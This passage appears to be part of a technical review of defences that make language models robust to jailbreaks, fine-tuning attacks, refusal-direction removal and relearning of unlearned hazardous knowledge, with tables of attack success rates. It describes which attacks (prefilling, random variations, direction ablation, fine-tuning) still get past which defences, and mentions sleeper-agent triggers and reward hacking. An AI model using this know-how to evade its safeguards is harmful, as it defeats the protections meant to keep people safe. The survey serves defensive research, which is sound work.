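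Gautam and colleagues used BCT to remove bad behaviour that inoculation had made conditional on a trigger. They fine-tuned three models on harmful advice about extreme sports, with an inoculation prompt. These models gave almost no misaligned answers without the prompt, but 28.9% to 40.4% of their answers were misaligned when it was present. They then sampled 200 answers without the prompt and trained each model to give the same answers with the prompt present. This cut the misalignment by 96% to 100%.

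Training the inoculated models on 200 ordinary instructions helped much less, so the improvement didn't come just from extra training. The improvement also held for paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and prompts that only hinted at the bad behaviour, where models trained on extreme sports had a misalignment rate of at most 3%. It was weaker against the most hostile generic prompts. Models trained on bad medical or financial advice had a rate of at most 4% on every test prompt except one telling the model to be malicious and evil.

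This case is close to ideal for consistency training, because the models behaved well on clean prompts and badly on wrapped ones. It also needed few labels, since removing misaligned answers from the 200 targets made little difference. But the developer needed the trigger, or something near it, and had it only because the same people had written the inoculation prompt. BCT can't copy good behaviour onto a sleeper agent's trigger if nobody knows what to put in the wrapped prompt.

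### Removing knowledge

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge there and tries to stop the model from using it. For unlearning, the developer supplies a forget set, which contains text on the subject to remove, and a retain set of ordinary text.

A generic stability objective can't do this alone, because it doesn't specify what the model should forget. A developer has to choose the subject first, and perturbations can then only make its removal more thorough.

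Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT to two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent makes the text in the forget set less likely, using the same "away" loss as refusal training. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) moves the latent states for that text towards a random vector while leaving the states for other text alone. In both cases, the LAT attacker perturbed the latent states to make the forgotten text likely again, and the model was trained to keep the knowledge suppressed despite these perturbations.

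The researchers tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that measure expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for dangerous details. Random guessing scores 25%. They then tried to recover the knowledge by training the model up to 20 times on just two examples from the forget set.

| Method and subject | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining on two examples |
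|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% |

Two examples can't teach a model biology, so the model must still have had most of the knowledge. Averaged over both methods and both subjects, the retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it.

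In the table's biology and cybersecurity comparisons, LAT helped mainly by suppressing more of the knowledge before relearning began, although those averages suggest that it slows relearning. On biology, the model trained with LAT regained 28.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 25.6 regained without it. On cybersecurity, both versions regained 6.6 points. The models trained with LAT still had lower scores after relearning because their scores were lower at the start.

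Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to help Llama-2-7B-chat forget Harry Potter. They scored how familiar the model seemed with the books when given a summary of them. The original model scored 0.575, an unlearning method without LAT reduced this to 0.116, and adding LAT reduced it to 0.039. The method also worked better with LAT when they asked in Spanish or used jailbreaks. LAT lowered the MMLU score from 45.6% to 43.9%, so some of the extra forgetting affected unrelated subjects.

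### Resisting an attacker who retrains the model

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it for much longer than Sheshadri and colleagues did. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained models specifically to withstand this. Their method, TAR, applies an ordinary safeguard such as unlearning, then minimises

λ₁ · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

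Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is those weights after a simulated attacker fine-tunes them. L_TR is small if the safeguard still works after the attack, and L_retain is small if the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λs set how much each loss counts.

At each training step, the simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for up to 64 steps. The developer then computes the change to the attacked weights that would make the safeguard hold better, and applies it to the original weights. As in LAT, the developer treats the attacker's perturbation as fixed during the update, but here the perturbation is a change to the weights.

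The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's loss, the model learned to resist only the first few steps of fine-tuning, after which the attacker quickly recovered. This resembles the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues found. Training the attacked model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over different tokens worked better, and eventually blocked the attacker throughout the simulated run.

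The experiments used up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average accuracy on WMDP before and after the attacks. The last column shows accuracy on unrelated exam subjects without and with the defence.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, before and after | TAR, before and after | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
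| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

Before the attacks, RMU appeared to work as well as TAR, but the attacks removed nearly all its effect. TAR kept average scores much closer to guessing. However, it lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss few developers would accept for a general-purpose model.

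TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary refusal-trained model. The model with circuit breakers had the highest rate, 84.8%, even though circuit breakers work well against jailbreaks on untampered models, so robustness to prompts doesn't guarantee robustness to changes in the weights.

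Vaccine, which prepares a model for shifts in its latent states, comes closer to a generic defence. Tamirisa and colleagues criticise Vaccine and four related methods as weakly robust or tested against only a few fine-tuning attacks. They confirmed the weakness in two of the five but did not test Vaccine, so their comparison doesn't show how it would handle the same 26 attacks.

TAR is targeted throughout, since the developer names the subject, supplies the dangerous text and simulates an attacker trying to recover it. Its protection was still uneven against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains only a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates (the size of each update) outside the range used in training. Tamirisa and colleagues found they could patch such gaps with more targeted training, which again requires the developer to know about the attack.

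## Does either kind of robustness hold against attacks nobody trained for?

Tamirisa and colleagues could patch the gaps in their defence because they had found them first. Developers often learn about a new jailbreak only after somebody has used it, so they need to know how well a model trained on one set of attacks resists others. Researchers test this in four ways, often without distinguishing them, and a good result on one test is weak evidence about the rest.

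Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse 100 harmful requests framed as role-play. The easiest test uses new requests in the same role-play. A model that passes has learned more than a list of forbidden topics, but it may still comply when the same request is written in cipher.

The training used only role-play, so a cipher would be a held-out attack. If the model resists ciphers too, that gives some reason to expect protection against similar disguises. Nobody has a good way to measure how similar two disguises are, so it's hard to know which others the protection covers.

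An adaptive attack comes closest to what a determined user would do. One success proves that the model has a weakness, but the model may still have one if the attack fails, because the attacker searched only within its budget. Han and colleagues got their near-perfect result for OPCT with an adaptive attacker and new requests, but the attacks used the role-play style that the model had trained on.

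Researchers can also change a model's latent states directly. Attackers can do the same with open models, but for other models this is a diagnostic test, which can show whether refusal depends on a single internal mechanism. Failing the test doesn't prove that a jailbreak exists, because there may be no prompt that produces the altered state.

Whether an attack is new depends on how the model was trained. R2D2 was trained against GCG, while the circuit-breaker models were not. In both cases GCG was also adaptive, since it searched for strings that worked on the model being tested.

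### What image models showed

Researchers working on image classifiers faced this problem years earlier. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 classifiers against eight kinds of attack. Four of these were new, including simulated fog and snow optimised to cause mistakes. The researchers scored each model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy achievable by training directly on that attack.

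The most popular attack used in training at the time limited how much any one pixel could change. The table shows the results as Kang and colleagues raised that limit.

| Pixel limit in training | Accuracy on normal images | Score against the training attack | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
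| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training tripled the score against unforeseen attacks, so some robustness carried over. Harder training further improved the model against the attack used in training but made it worse against the others. A developer who tested only with the training attack would have chosen a limit of 16 and missed this loss.

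Adding a second training attack barely helped. Training with a limit on the total size of the change, rather than on the change to each pixel, gave a score of 50.7 against unforeseen attacks. Training against both kinds of change took twice the computation and gave 50.9. A method that uses no attacker, but mixes random alterations of each training image, raised a standard classifier's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its normal accuracy. In a later version of the paper, Kaufmann and colleagues added eighteen new attacks and found that other training strategies beat the standard robustness techniques.

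Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to train a model to withstand any change to an image that a person wouldn't notice. They estimated how noticeable a change was by measuring the distance between a neural network's activations for the original and altered images, which matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. The model had not trained on any of the five attacks used to test it, and it classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five, compared with 0.5% and 12.3% for models trained with the two standard limits on image changes.

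That is a large improvement, but *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) points out that the perceptual attack used in training already includes a large portion of the five test attacks. The experiment therefore shows the value of training on a wide range of changes, but is weaker evidence about changes outside that range. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest perceptual attack still cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%.

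### When robustness to one attack carries to another

Dai and colleagues asked what would have to be true for training against a set of changes S to protect a model against a larger set T. They split the model into a feature extractor h and a head, as in LAT, and measured how far the allowed changes can move the features:

V(h, S) = average over inputs x of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖, for x₁ and x₂ in S(x)

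S(x) contains every version of x that the attacker may produce. The extra loss from facing T instead of S is provably at most a constant multiplied by the variation, V(h, T). The constant depends on how sharply the head's output and the loss change when the features change.

A developer can't compute V(h, T) for an unknown attack. The theory therefore needs a link between the two variations, a function s such that

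V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

where s(v) shrinks to zero as v does. In plain words, if the practised attacks barely move a model's features, the unpractised ones must barely move them either. This has to hold for every feature extractor that the training could produce.

Sometimes it does. If the features are a fixed multiple of the input, doubling the size of the allowed change doubles the variation, so s(v) = 2v works. But if S contains only the unaltered input, V(h, S) is zero for every model, even models that T can easily break. No suitable s exists then, because s(0) must be zero.

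The theory suggests making V(h, S) small during training, so Dai and colleagues added it as a penalty. The penalty needs no labels because it only compares two altered versions of the same image. With the penalty, the share of CIFAR-10 images that one model classified correctly under every attack tested rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%.

The condition almost certainly fails for language models in general. A backdoored model is a clear counterexample, because its latent states can stay stable under every wrapping a developer tries and still change completely when the trigger appears. A request in cipher may be a milder case, because a model could learn to ignore role-play without learning anything about encoded text.

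However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. When it fails, the developer loses the guarantee, but robustness may still carry over in practice. For language models, we need experiments to find out whether it does.

### Covering more of the prompts people might write

Models that withstand optimised adversarial strings can still fail when somebody translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because existing methods search thoroughly around each prompt in a small dataset but neglect prompts unlike the ones in it.

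Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to fill this gap. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in any part of a text, so it can generate many different prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect, and applied embedding-space training to those.

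A theorem supports the approach. If the loss is at most M, and the generated prompts differ from the true distribution by at most ε on average, the risk measured on generated prompts is within 2Mε of the true risk. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1. But the theorem assumes that the generated prompts closely match the true distribution, and it bounds only the average risk, so an attacker could still find a single prompt that works.

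The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful behaviours for Llama-3-8B. "Random variations" means trying many randomly altered copies of a request, and "generated prompts" come from a diffusion model. The "any attack" column also counts repeated attempts with the plain request.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
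| Embedding-space training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Targeted LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts, no attacker | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The older methods weren't trained against the generated prompts, and all of these methods failed badly when tested on them. This is strong evidence that low attack success rates for GCG and PAIR don't imply general robustness.

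However, the procedure that generated these prompts also produced DAT's training data, so for DAT they are a familiar attack applied to new requests. Almost all of DAT's lead comes from that column. Against GCG and PAIR, DAT did slightly worse than MixAT on this model. On Qwen2.5-14B, it did better than embedding-space training against both attacks and about as well as MixAT. Hu and colleagues have shown that their method closes the gap they identified, but not that it protects better against other unfamiliar attacks.

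In the version of DAT with no attacker, varied prompts alone protected the model against similar prompts but left it vulnerable to random variations, which embedding-space training blocks completely. The two parts of DAT seem to cover different weaknesses.

When Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of this attack fell from 54% to 22%. The prompts also have to elicit harmful answers to be useful. In a separate comparison at equal compliance, training on the 16 most effective prompts blocked the attack 78% of the time, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated latent attacks, where variety stopped helping once the perturbations no longer produced harmful answers. DAT therefore depends on more knowledge of the harm than ordinary refusal training, since somebody has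 to supply harmful answers and select the prompts that elicit them.

### Changing latent states directly

Random noise in a single layer can break a refusal. In Gu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, noise at the most vulnerable layer broke refusals for 41% of harmful requests, and a perturbation that followed the gradient for a harmful answer broke them for 82%. Their defence trains models only against random noise.

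The paper tests the trained models on requests from two other collections. On one, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 62.8% to 15.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 37.1% to 33.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper doesn't say clearly whether the noise was switched on for this test. It probably was, because Llama gave unsafe answers to 45.5% of the requests in the other collection before training, and the paper reports that without noise Llama almost never answered such requests. If so, the test used new requests but not a new attack. Small changes in these rates are weak evidence, since the judge model agreed with human labels only 79% of the time.

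Removing the refusal direction is a more precise intervention. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. One had only its developer's ordinary safety training, one also had embedding-space training, and one had untargeted LAT at layer 4. For each version, they computed the refusal direction from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, removed it from the latent states, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

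| Version | Refusals after removing its own refusal direction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 20.4% | 16.9% to 23.9% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% | 33.9% to 42.3% |
| Untargeted LAT | 16.9% | 13.7% to 20.1% |

LAT left the model clearly more vulnerable than embedding-space training did. Abbas and colleagues also call the LAT model more vulnerable than the one given ordinary safety training, but the intervals for those two models overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The LAT model did somewhat better when they removed a direction computed from another version of the model. The direction computed from the LAT model was the most damaging for all three versions.

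To explain this, Abbas and colleagues examined how LAT had changed the way the model represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests. They subtracted the latent states for each pair of requests and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of those differences. The two leading directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, compared with about 54% under ordinary safety training. They conclude that LAT concentrates refusal, so a single vector captures it better.

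This explanation is incomplete. Most of the extra concentration was in the second direction, whose share rose from about 5% to 20%, while the first direction's share rose only from 49% to 54%. Removing one direction leaves the other in place, yet the model still stopped refusing most requests. Spreading refusal over two directions apparently doesn't help unless each can trigger a refusal on its own.

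### Building several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, deliberately tried to build this kind of redundancy. A fail-closed safety system keeps blocking when one of its parts breaks. They argue that current models fail open, because suppressing one refusal direction is often enough to make a model comply.

Their method runs for ten rounds. In each round, they search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, then train the model to refuse with that direction and all the earlier ones removed. If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything found so far, the latent state h becomes

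h′ = h − QQᵀh

Suppose the first two refusal directions lie along the first two axes. Removing both turns the state (3, 4, 5) into (0, 0, 5), and the model has to learn to refuse using what remains. ReFAT and DeepRefusal remove only one direction at a time, so they don't force the model to learn a separate one.

On Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a version where each round removed only the latest direction, removing all ten raised it to 97%. This is good evidence that removing the directions together creates redundancy, but the model probably doesn't have ten independent ways to refuse. When Coalson and Hong added each direction on its own, only three pushed compliance with harmless requests below 10%, and the last five were barely active on harmful prompts. A direction found by a fresh search of the finished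 model still broke refusal 17% of the time.

The table compares defences on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt column averages results over six types of jailbreak. The next column averages results over two ways of finding and removing a refusal direction, and covers four of the models. The XSTest column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the models answered.

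| Training | Prompt attacks succeeded | Attacks succeeded with refusal direction removed | XSTest answered | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 75.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| Refusal training with recovery examples | 11.1% | 12.1% | 58.8% | 4.9 |
| Embedding-space training | 4.5% | 5.4% | 46.4% | 5.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 11.8% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Targeted LAT | 2.1% | 22.4% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
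| Fail-closed training | 1.6% | 2.5% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

Fail-closed training has the lowest rates in both attack columns, but its lead over targeted LAT against prompt attacks is only 0.44 percentage points and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.051). It has a clearer advantage in keeping the models useful, though that comparison somewhat favours it because Coalson and Hong trained on 200 XSTest prompts and measured over-refusal on 50 others from the same collection.

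The defences rank differently in the two attack columns. Targeted LAT came second against prompts but last among the defences when the researchers removed a refusal direction. Embedding-space training withstood that removal better than LAT on three of the four models, as it had in Abbas and colleagues' experiment. A model can therefore resist most jailbreaks while its refusals still depend heavily on one direction.

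An experiment with Gemma-2-9B shows how a prompt can exploit this dependence. Refusal training with recovery examples did not protect the model against an attack that scrambles word order, which succeeded 82% of the time both before and after training. The attack suppressed the model's refusal direction by 96%. When Coalson and Hong restored that direction as the model wrote its answer, the success rate fell to zero. Adding a random vector of the same length instead hardly changed the success rate.

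### Attackers that respond to the defence

Three of the six prompt attacks, including GCG and PAIR, searched for prompts that worked on each defended model. They were adaptive in a limited sense, because their search method stayed the same for every model. An attacker who knew about fail-closed training might instead look for a prompt that suppresses several refusal directions at once.

The attacks were also not entirely new to the defence. Coalson and Hong chose which of the ten training rounds to keep by testing on 50 separate harmful prompts with every attack type except GCG, though the model didn't train on those attacks. A human-written test set similarly influenced Casper and colleagues' choice of layer.

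A different type of attack can undo most of the protection. Fail-closed Llama-3-8B had the lowest average attack success rate of the five fail-closed models in the six-attack test, at 0.5%, but prefilling still worked on it 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. The other four models resisted prefilling better, and its average success rate across all five was 21.7%, down from 49.6% without the defence. Many chat services don't allow prefilling, but anyone running an open model can use it.

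Attackers can also sometimes get past both defences by retrying a request with random variations. With up to 7,200 variations per request, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against fail-closed Llama-2-7B, compared with 20% for targeted LAT and 98% for the original model. On Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 12% for the fail-closed model, 10% for targeted LAT and 82% for the original, so neither defence was clearly better.

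*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, found that stronger adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences it examined, including many originally reported to have very low attack success rates. This is a good reason to treat the low rates in this section as provisional, particularly where only a method's inventors have tested it.

### What the protection costs

Most of these defences make models refuse harmless requests more often. In Hu and colleagues' tests, DAT cut compliance on XSTest from 66.0% to 46.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 74.8% to 46.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. Embedding-space training reduced Llama's compliance by the same amount, so most of the drop probably comes from the attacker rather than the generated prompts. These figures can't be compared with those of Coalson and Hong, who measured 98% compliance for the untrained Llama-3-8B on a smaller sample with a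 simple keyword check.

Multiple-choice accuracy can hide the damage that training does to a model. In Coalson and Hong's experiment, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on six general tests rose slightly after embedding-space training, from 61.2% to 62.1%. But its conversation score fell from 6.4 to 5.3, and it answered only 18% of the XSTest requests.

Gu and colleagues report almost no loss of ability, but they chose their final models to limit that loss. After training, they averaged the new weights with the original ones, using a mix that lowered accuracy on a common-sense test by no more than five percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the mix was 10% new weights and 90% original. This model's robustness to noise also improved the least.

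### From small models to frontier models

The language models that Hu, Gu, Abbas, Coalson and their colleagues trained had between 2 and 14 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues also attacked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with latent noise, but they didn't train it to resist. Researchers have good reasons to train small models, since they need access to the weights, which outsiders generally can't get for frontier models, and attacks take a lot of computing time. Coalson and Hong estimate that their project took 5,200 hours of GPU time, about 80% of it to create jailbreaks. Repeating the work on a frontier model would take far more.

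Frontier models differ from the tested models in more than size. Coalson and Hong left out models trained to reason before answering, and say that such models may refuse through other mechanisms that their method might not affect. Reasoning also gives attackers something else to tamper with, as Shah and colleagues showed by replacing a model's reasoning. Frontier models also work as agents, which exposes them to prompt injection, an attack that none of the tests in this section covers.

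Some evidence comes from larger commercial models from 2025. Irpan and colleagues applied consistency training to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI studied covert actions in o3, but neither study compared generic with targeted latent training. Extrapolating from the small models is also risky, because the effect of consistency training on reward hacking reversed in the largest models that Africa and Mani tested.
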